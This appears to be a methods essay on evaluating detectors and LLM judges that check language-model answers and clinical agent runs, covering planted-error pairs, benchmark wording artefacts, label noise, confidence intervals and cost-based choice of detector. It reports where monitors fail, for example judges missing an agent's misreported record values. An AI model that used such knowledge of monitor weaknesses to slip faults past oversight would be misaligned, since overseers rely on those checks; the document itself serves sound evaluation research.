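They argue that with detectors this weak, only pairs can separate skill from a habit of flagging. Their results contradict this, because balanced accuracy also showed that most of the models were close to chance. Pairs also reduce the effect of chance on the difference between the flagging rates, if the verdicts on the two notes tend to agree. At MedGemma 27B's rates, that difference has a margin of error of about 6 points with 286 pairs, compared with 8 points for the same number of unrelated notes.

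Pairs can also show where a detector goes wrong. Each model had to quote the text it considered faulty. In the MS-Test pairs where a model flagged both notes, its quotation from the faulty note matched the planted error 69% of the time, compared with 13% for a randomly chosen sentence. The models often found the right sentence but couldn't tell which version was wrong. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the sentence may simply have stood out. A diagnosis, for example, is an obvious place to look for an error whether or not it has been changed.

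How often a model flagged notes could vary with the language of the notes and the prompt. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Seven models went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few on at least one test set when prompted to be cautious. Llama 3.1 70B's both-correct rate on MedErrBench-EN ranged from 9% to 45% depending on the prompt and the sampling method.

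The pairs have some weaknesses. MEDEC doesn't say which notes belong together, so Zhang and Beheshti matched them by shared words. The 190 faulty Japanese notes are paired with only 105 clean ones, so a false alarm on one clean note can count against several pairs. All the planted errors replace one statement with another, so the results don't cover missing information. The models tested are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

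### Planted faults in an agent's actions

Planted errors can also test detectors that check what an agent does. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) started with 193 correct runs in a simulated patient-record system, where an agent looks up laboratory results and orders drugs or tests. Ghafouri made 416 copies with one fault each, such as an order for the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

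Ghafouri's main measure is the share of pairs in which a judge flagged only the faulty run, minus the share in which it flagged only the correct one. This equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, calculated over the pairs.

When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. Their score had to average about zero because the correct and faulty versions looked identical to them. They flagged 56% of the correct runs, so they must have flagged about the same share of these faulty ones. A test with only faulty runs would have credited them with finding more than half the faults.

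The score rose to 0.75 when the judges saw the whole run. Much of the improvement came from the record system's replies, which added 0.39 to the score the judges achieved with the agent's actions alone. The agent's written reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the records.

A detector might also react to signs of editing instead of the fault. To test this, Ghafouri made 60 copies with harmless changes, such as a different order of fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal. These changes made little difference to the judges' verdicts, so editing alone probably doesn't explain the results.

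The overall score still depends on which faults she chose to plant. When the judges could see the whole run, they flagged 98% of the wrong-patient faults on average, but only 49% of the misreported values. If four in five of an agent's real faults were misreported values and the rest were wrong-patient faults, average sensitivity would be 59%, compared with 88% if the proportions were reversed.

Ghafouri estimates that 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. These figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the judge found 49% of real faults instead of the 85% it found in the test, about 16% of its flags would be right at a 1% failure rate. Real correct runs may also cause more false alarms, because the correct runs in the test had all either passed two automatic checks or followed a script.

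The agents' unedited runs show how planted and natural faults can differ. To plant a skipped check, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory request that should come before an order and left the order in place. Among the 587 unedited runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, a stricter checker found nine with a missing laboratory check. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify that decision. A judge that detects an order placed without a laboratory result might miss the skipped check when there is no order.

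### When the wording gives the label away

Some hallucination benchmarks use wrong answers that another model wrote on request. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers. Their wording may differ from that of the correct answers in ways unrelated to truth, and a detector may learn those differences.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for this problem in six benchmarks with 22 detection methods. In four of these, the detector's input contains answer text that the benchmark supplies, while in the other two the checked model writes its own answers. As a control, the study also scored the answers with a simple measure of word similarity that uses no information from inside the model.

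| Benchmark with supplied answers | AUROC of the word-similarity control |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 |
| Legal case questions | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 |

An AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval therefore isn't evidence that a detector can recognise hallucinations. The researchers' own probe on activations, DRIFT, reached that score but fell to 0.62 on answers that the model had written itself. The change in wording may not explain the whole drop, because the new test also replaced ChatGPT's errors with the model's own, which may be harder to find. Both explanations are reasons not to rely on the original score.

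Hussain and Kantarcioglu applied three checks to results with an AUROC above 0.85. They resampled the test set to get a confidence interval, whose lower end had to be above 0.80. They shuffled the labels to check that the score fell to about 0.5. They also required the detector to beat the word-similarity control by more than 0.05. Only three results passed, all on HaluBench, one of the benchmarks where the model writes its own answers.

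Of these checks, only the comparison with the control tests whether a detector relies on clues in the wording. A detector that relied entirely on such clues would still have a narrow confidence interval, and its score would fall to 0.5 with shuffled labels, just as a good detector's would. Even the comparison isn't conclusive, because the control is a crude measure of similarity, and a detector could beat it by using subtler features of the text. The clues don't help every detector. SAPLMA, an older probe, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval.

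*PARALLAX* is inconsistent about the control. It describes the control as being at chance on HaluBench and RAGTruth, the two benchmarks with the model's own answers, but its main results give 0.77 for HaluBench and no figure for RAGTruth. If 0.77 is right, HaluBench also contains clues in the wording, and DRIFT's score of 0.915 there is less impressive. The published formula for the control is also unclear, because it compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer and so gives one number per question instead of one per answer. The drop from 0.96 to 0.62 doesn't depend on the control, so it is stronger evidence.

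### Wrong reference labels

Labelling mistakes do most damage when one class is rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The graders recognise all 200 but also mark 196 (2%) of the 9,800 correct answers as wrong, so 396 answers are labelled as errors. A perfect detector flags only the 200 real ones, so its measured sensitivity is 200 / 396, or about 0.51, and its measured AUROC is about 0.75. The model's failure rate also appears to be 4% instead of 2%.

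If graders mislabel 2% of both correct and wrong answers, a perfect detector gets these scores:

| True failure rate | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 98% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Resampling to an even split doesn't correct wrong labels. In the example with 396 supposed errors, about half of any sample from them would still be correct answers. Rechecking those 396 labels would fix this and take far less work than checking all 10,000.

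Random labelling mistakes make a good detector look worse, but mistakes that depend on the same feature of the answers that the detector uses can make a poor detector look good.

### Labels based on word overlap

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common source of such mistakes, automatic labelling with ROUGE-L. This metric measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. Many researchers label an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

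This penalises long answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a 12-word sentence that gave the author and the correct year. Only one word matches the reference answer, "1813", so the score is about 0.15 and the answer counts as a hallucination. In another case, the model answered "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

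The researchers relabelled the answers with GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table shows how this changed the AUROC of four detectors on Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary between repeated samples.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with GPT-4o mini labels |
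|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Answer length was the best of the four detectors with the old labels because ROUGE-L had marked long answers as wrong. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length for this model, so it probably benefited in the same way. Semantic entropy moved from last place to first with the new labels.

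*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but calculates it relative to the new, lower score. The fall is 31% relative to the old score. This was the largest change among the established detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy over three datasets rose by about 0.01. The gap between the two kinds of label was mostly smaller when the prompt included examples of short answers.

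The new labels also changed the failure rate. Mistral's measured accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8% to 39.0%, so its failure rate fell from 92% to 61%. This affects AUPRC: semantic entropy's fell from 0.96 to 0.73, but an uninformative detector's would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.61. The lower failure rate can't explain the changes in AUROC, which occurred because different answers now count as wrong.

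The new labels are better but not perfect. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and GPT-4o mini's agreement score with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't show how often either method is wrong on ordinary answers. GPT-4o mini may also have biases, and a detector that shares them would again score too high.

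## How to choose models and datasets for a fair comparison of detectors

The right test set for comparing detectors depends on what the researchers want to find out. Three questions are common, and each requires different data and different models for the detectors to check.

| Question | Checked models | Data | Result to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which detector is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones? | Several, from different developers, with a range of failure rates | The same answers for every detector, with enough wrong and correct ones from each model | Balanced accuracy or within-task AUROC for each model |
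| Which detector is best for a particular use? | The model that people will use | A random sample of the real tasks | Expected harm at the chosen threshold |
| Do detectors keep up as models improve? | A series of models from weak to strong | Tasks that every model sometimes fails and sometimes solves | Change in sensitivity and specificity from model to model |

Collot and colleagues give an example in which the better of two judges depends on the metric. The judges, at Meta, looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. Judge A found 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B found 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

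Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. That is true for comparing how often different models break the rules, which is their purpose, because a judge with a higher balanced accuracy shrinks the measured differences between models less. Someone who has to deal with the flags might prefer B. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so for that person A is better only if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

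They also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges, where the goal was to pick the one that would best rank five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the right choice 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had random sensitivities and false-alarm rates between 0 and 1, so many were useless or worse than chance. The judges on a real shortlist would be more alike, and the percentages could be quite different.

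### Running every detector on the same answers

Researchers should collect the answers once and run every detector on the same stored copies. Otherwise a detector may look better only because it had easier answers to check.

A case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how large this effect can be. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, checked two small models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The balanced accuracies below are for biology.

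| Judge | Answers from Gemma 3 12B | Answers from Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Gemma 4 31B scores higher than Mistral Large on both Gemma 3's and Qwen's answers. But if one research group had tested Gemma 4 31B on Gemma 3's answers and another had tested Mistral Large on Qwen's, Mistral Large would have seemed better by ten points.

If a detector reads activations or compares repeated samples, researchers have to store those along with the answers, using the same version of the checked model and the same settings. A detector that requires changes to the checked model can't use the stored answers, so researchers have to compare whole systems, including how often each one is wrong.

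A fair comparison also needs one rule for unusable verdicts, for example when a judge runs out of space before reaching a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues count such a verdict as half "correct" and half "incorrect". Excluding these cases would favour a detector that fails to give usable verdicts on the hardest answers.

Medical researchers have a checklist, QUADAS-C, for comparisons of diagnostic tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, they use it to check whether every patient took all the tests or researchers assigned the tests at random, and whether the people who read one result knew the other. Random assignment is useful when one of the detectors is a human reviewer, who might remember an answer from an earlier round.

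### Choosing the checked models and the tasks

Testing a detector on one model's responses isn't enough to support a general claim about it. Collot and colleagues recommend that a labelled set include responses from several models, because each model has its own kinds of error. A detector may also do worse on a model from its own family, so the selection should include weak and strong models from at least two developers. If all the strong models come from one developer, researchers can't tell whether a drop in sensitivity is due to the models' strength or to their being in the same family as the detector.

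To measure how a change of model affects a detector, researchers should compare the models on the same tasks. They can follow Zhou and colleagues, who measured sensitivity only on tasks that every model had failed at least once and specificity only on tasks that every model had solved at least once, using one answer per task from each model. Using all the stored answers would have given more weight to the tasks on which a model had more wrong answers (for sensitivity) or more correct ones (for specificity), and those tasks differ from model to model.

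This selection leaves out every task that any of the models always solves or always fails. Adding one very strong model to the comparison can therefore remove most of the easy tasks from every model's evaluation. More tasks remain when the models make more attempts at each one. If a model fails a task 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of failing at least once in 64 attempts, but only an 18% chance in ten.

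Drawing one answer per task also changes the mix of errors. Suppose a model fails half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a detector flags 60% of the errors on the first half and 90% on the second. With one error from each task, the detector's sensitivity is 75%. In ordinary use, 90% of errors come from the tasks the model usually fails, so its sensitivity is 63%. The first figure suits comparisons between models, but a developer who wants to know how many errors the detector will miss needs the second.

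### Counting the rarer kind of answer

Whether a model is usable in a comparison depends on how many correct or incorrect answers it has produced, whichever is fewer. The failure rate alone doesn't determine this number, since a model that fails 2% of the time produces 20 errors in 1,000 answers and 400 in 20,000.

Suppose a detector flags 16 of 20 errors, so that its measured sensitivity is 80%. A suitable margin of error comes from the Wilson interval. For a measured share p of n answers, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

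(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A test with 20 errors gives a range of 58% to 92% for the share of errors the detector catches, so it may miss as many as two errors in five or as few as one in twelve.

Researchers often use a simpler interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the normal approximation. If the detector flagged all 20 errors, this interval would run from 100% to 100%, as though there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on the spread of results when the data are resampled many times, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals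 and simple Bayesian ones did well.

For larger samples, the simple formula is good enough for planning. The number of errors needed to measure a sensitivity of 0.80 to within five percentage points is:

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 246

At a failure rate of 2%, researchers would have to collect and label about 12,300 answers to find about 246 errors. Estimating a specificity of 0.90 with the same precision requires 139 correct answers, which are hard to collect when the checked model rarely succeeds.

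| Failure rate | Answers needed for 246 errors | Answers needed for 139 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12,300 | 142 |
| 20% | 1,230 | 174 |
| 50% | 492 | 278 |
| 80% | 308 | 695 |
| 98% | 251 | 6,950 |

Only the larger number in each row matters. If a model succeeds in only 20 of 1,000 runs and the detector passes 18 of those, the confidence interval for specificity is 70% to 97%, so the detector could be discarding anywhere from 3% to 30% of successful runs.

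The best way to divide a labelling budget between right and wrong answers also depends on what is being estimated. For the example detector, the estimate of balanced accuracy is most precise if about 57% of the labelled answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues work out the best division for using the flags to estimate how often a model fails. For a model that fails 2% of the time, their formula would put only about 3% of the labels on wrong answers, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. They suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind to roughly estimate the detector's error rates, then deciding how to divide the rest.

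Researchers usually have to label answers to learn which ones are wrong. Errors are more common among the answers that a detector flagged, but if researchers label only those, they won't find the errors it missed, and its sensitivity will seem to be 100%. If that detector is one of those being compared, the comparison will also favour it. To avoid this, researchers can also label a random sample of the answers that the detector passed and give each of them more weight. If they label one in eight of the passed answers, each miss they find counts as eight.

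### Testing the difference between two detectors

If two detectors have judged the same answers, researchers can compare them answer by answer. Suppose the test set contains 100 errors, and detector X flags 80 of them while detector Y flags 70.

| | Y flags the error | Y misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| X flags the error | 67 | 13 |
| X misses the error | 3 | 17 |

Detectors X and Y agree on 84 of the 100 errors, and those 84 don't show which detector is better. Of the other 16, X caught 13 and Y caught 3. If the detectors were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, according to McNemar's test. The corresponding 95% interval for the 10-point difference is 2 to 18 points. A researcher who treated the two results as separate experiments would get an interval of −2 to 22 and couldn't rule out that the detectors are equally good.

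*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons of this kind for language models in general, and calculating in advance how large a difference a test could detect. If X and Y disagree on 16% of errors, about 120 errors are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Without pairing, each detector would need its own set of about 290. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

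McNemar's test assumes that the answers are independent, but several attempts at the same task aren't. A detector that misses an error once is likely to miss it again when the model repeats it. Suppose 246 errors come from about 25 tasks, ten from each, and the detector's verdicts on errors from the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The 246 errors carry only as much information as 66 independent ones, and the margin of error is almost 10 points instead of 5.

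Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole tasks. They draw tasks at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test, keeping every attempt and every detector's verdict with its task. They then recalculate the difference between the detectors, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions it asks in several wordings, resampling questions rather than wordings.

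The correction for questions that share a passage can be large. Miller measured Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correction tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

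New tasks therefore usually help more than further attempts at the old ones. In an example from Miller where task difficulty is spread evenly, making two attempts per task instead of one reduces the variance of a model's average score by a third. Four attempts reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Within-task AUROC still requires repeated attempts.

Resampling by task is less reliable when there are few tasks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals for grouped questions were also too narrow in small tests, even with the usual correction for grouping. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ. If only ten or twenty tasks have both outcomes, researchers should treat any interval from resampling as too narrow.

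### Whether the test set should have the real failure rate

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends keeping every labelled example, measuring sensitivity and the false-alarm rate as precisely as possible, and using Bayes' rule to calculate precision for any failure rate. It argues against discarding data to make the test set match the failure rate expected in use, such as 1%.

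They tested this on an image classifier that had to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of a large image collection. To see how it would perform if agamas made up 1%, they first used all the images and converted the results to that rate. Then they randomly discarded non-agama images until agamas made up 1% of the remaining 5,000, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves from the reduced sets varied considerably, although each set would have been a reasonable size for a balanced problem. The classifier and the agama pictures were the same each time, so the variation came only from which non-agama images remained.

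When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate is the main weak point in estimates of precision. Brabec and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.05 percentage points, its relative error is 50%. With a sensitivity of 60%, give or take 6 points, precision could then be uncertain by as much as 31 percentage points, depending on the failure rate. At this false-alarm rate, a test with 10,000 correct answers would produce only about ten false alarms, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the result.

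They also show that rankings by F1 or AUPRC can change with the share of positives, just as the accuracy ranking of detectors A and B did. A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, while B has 0.50 and 0.95. B has the higher F1 if the checked model fails less than 28% of the time, and A if it fails more often. For accuracy, the ranking changes at 47%. If the model fails 35% of the time, a researcher could therefore rank A first by choosing F1 or B first by choosing accuracy. The F1 ranking of Collot and colleagues' two judges would reverse if violations made up more than about 11% of the responses instead of 8.3%.

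As Brabec and colleagues point out, researchers could pick a rate of positive cases at which their own method wins. They suggest plotting precision, F1 or AUPRC over a range of rates instead of a single value, and marking the test set's rate on the plot. Readers can then look up the score at the rate that applies to them. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a precision of 98.5% when 10% of cases are positive, 86% at 1%, 38% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%.

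Two of the same researchers, Brabec and Machlica, had written two years earlier that a test set should resemble the true distribution as closely as possible, "Ideally without any sampling at all." They were concerned that researchers who keep all the rare cases and discard most of the common ones will report a precision that is too high. Their advice differs less from the later paper's than it seems, because they allowed for conversion when a natural sample is impractical.

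A stronger argument for natural samples is that conversion changes the number of wrong answers but assumes that wrong and correct answers are each as easy to recognize as before. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of a new diabetes test that family doctors first try on people with symptoms or risk factors. If the test is meant for screening everyone, the sensitivity measured in this first group will be too high and the specificity too low. No formula that uses only the prevalence can correct this. Similarly, a test set built from user complaints probably contains too many obvious errors, because users complain about the errors they notice.

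Brabec and colleagues' method is sound when the test set differs from real use only in the number of wrong and correct answers, for example because researchers sampled at random within each class. Researchers need a natural sample when their selection changes what the answers are like, as it does when they choose harder tasks, check a different model or plant errors. They can often combine the two approaches by drawing tasks at random from real use, keeping every labelled answer from the model that people will use, and calculating the results for a range of failure rates around the measured one. If this yields too few errors, they can add a second set with more errors and report it separately.

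Once the detector is in use, a developer can also check the conversion by labeling 100 randomly chosen flags and counting the real errors. At a failure rate of 4%, the example detector should have a precision of 25%. A count between about 17 and 34 would be consistent with that prediction, while a count of 8 would mean that the failure rate, the errors or the correct answers differ from those in the test. This check may not reveal a fall in sensitivity if the failure rate has also risen, because the two changes can cancel out. To look for missed errors, the developer has to label some of the passed answers too.

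### What to report

Readers can convert and compare results only if researchers publish enough detail. A useful report includes:

- the failure rate of each checked model, with the number of answers and tasks
- the four counts in the two-by-two table, for each detector and each checked model
- the score that the better constant detector would get on the same answers
- sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and how the intervals allow for repeated tasks
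- the results for each checked model, before any average
- how the researchers chose the threshold, and on which data

The four counts are the most useful results to publish, because readers can use them to calculate every other score at a fixed threshold. The STARD 2015 guidelines for medical reporting call for a table of these counts, but researchers don't always provide one. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of programs that listen for breathing problems in children, tried to reconstruct the missing tables from other published figures and often couldn't. One table isn't enough for detectors that produce scores, but researchers could publish the score and label for every answer, which would let readers build the table for any threshold.

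Results for each model matter because an average across models can hide a detector's failure on one of them. Suppose researchers test a detector on 1,000 answers from each of two models.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 30 of 50 | 430 of 550 |
| Correct answers passed | 450 of 500 | 874 of 950 | 1,324 of 1,450 |
| Sensitivity | 80% (76–83%) | 60% (46–72%) | 78% |
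| Specificity | 90% (87–92%) | 92% (90–94%) | 91% |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the better constant detector | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The combined sensitivity of 78% is almost the same as the sensitivity for the weaker model, because that model made 500 of the 550 errors. A reader who saw only the last column wouldn't know that the detector misses two in five of the stronger model's errors. Accuracy doesn't show this either, because it is higher for the stronger model.

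### Choosing between two detectors for two uses

With these figures, a developer can choose between detectors A and B for a particular use. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.75 against 0.725, but the better choice depends on the model's failure rate and on how serious missed errors and false alarms are in that use.

In the first case, a model summarises contracts and gets 5% of them wrong. A false alarm costs $4 of a reviewer's time. A missed error costs $200 more than one the reviewer catches. In the second case, an agent writes software and fails 60% of the time. Flagged programs are discarded, so a false alarm wastes a correct one worth $50. A miss costs only $10, because later tests catch the fault.

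| Per 1,000 answers | Contracts: misses | Contracts: false alarms | Contracts: cost | Software: misses | Software: false alarms | Software: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5 | 380 | $2,520 | 60 | 160 | $8,600 |
| Detector B | 25 | 47.5 | $5,190 | 300 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Pass everything | 50 | 0 | $10,000 | 600 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 950 | $3,800 | 0 | 400 | $20,000 |

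A is the better choice for the contracts and B for the software. Choosing by accuracy would have led to the wrong detector both times. On the contracts, B is 93% accurate and A only 62%, but using A costs half as much. On the software, A is 78% accurate and B 68%, but using A costs more than having no detector. Choosing by balanced accuracy would have led to A for both uses, which is wrong for the software.

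The developer should also check whether the choice could be due to chance. If the contract figures come from a test with 50 errors, A's sensitivity could be as low as 79% and B's as high as 63%. Even then, A would be cheaper, at about $3,660 compared with $3,850 for B. But A would cost only slightly less than flagging everything, so the evidence that A is worth using at all is weaker than the evidence that it beats B.

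The developer would have to redo the calculation for a new model. If the next version got only 1% of the contracts wrong and both detectors worked as well as before, A would cost $1,784 per 1,000 contracts and B $1,198. B is cheaper when the failure rate is below about 1.7%. The new version's errors might also be harder to find, and the developer can only learn this by labelling some of its answers.
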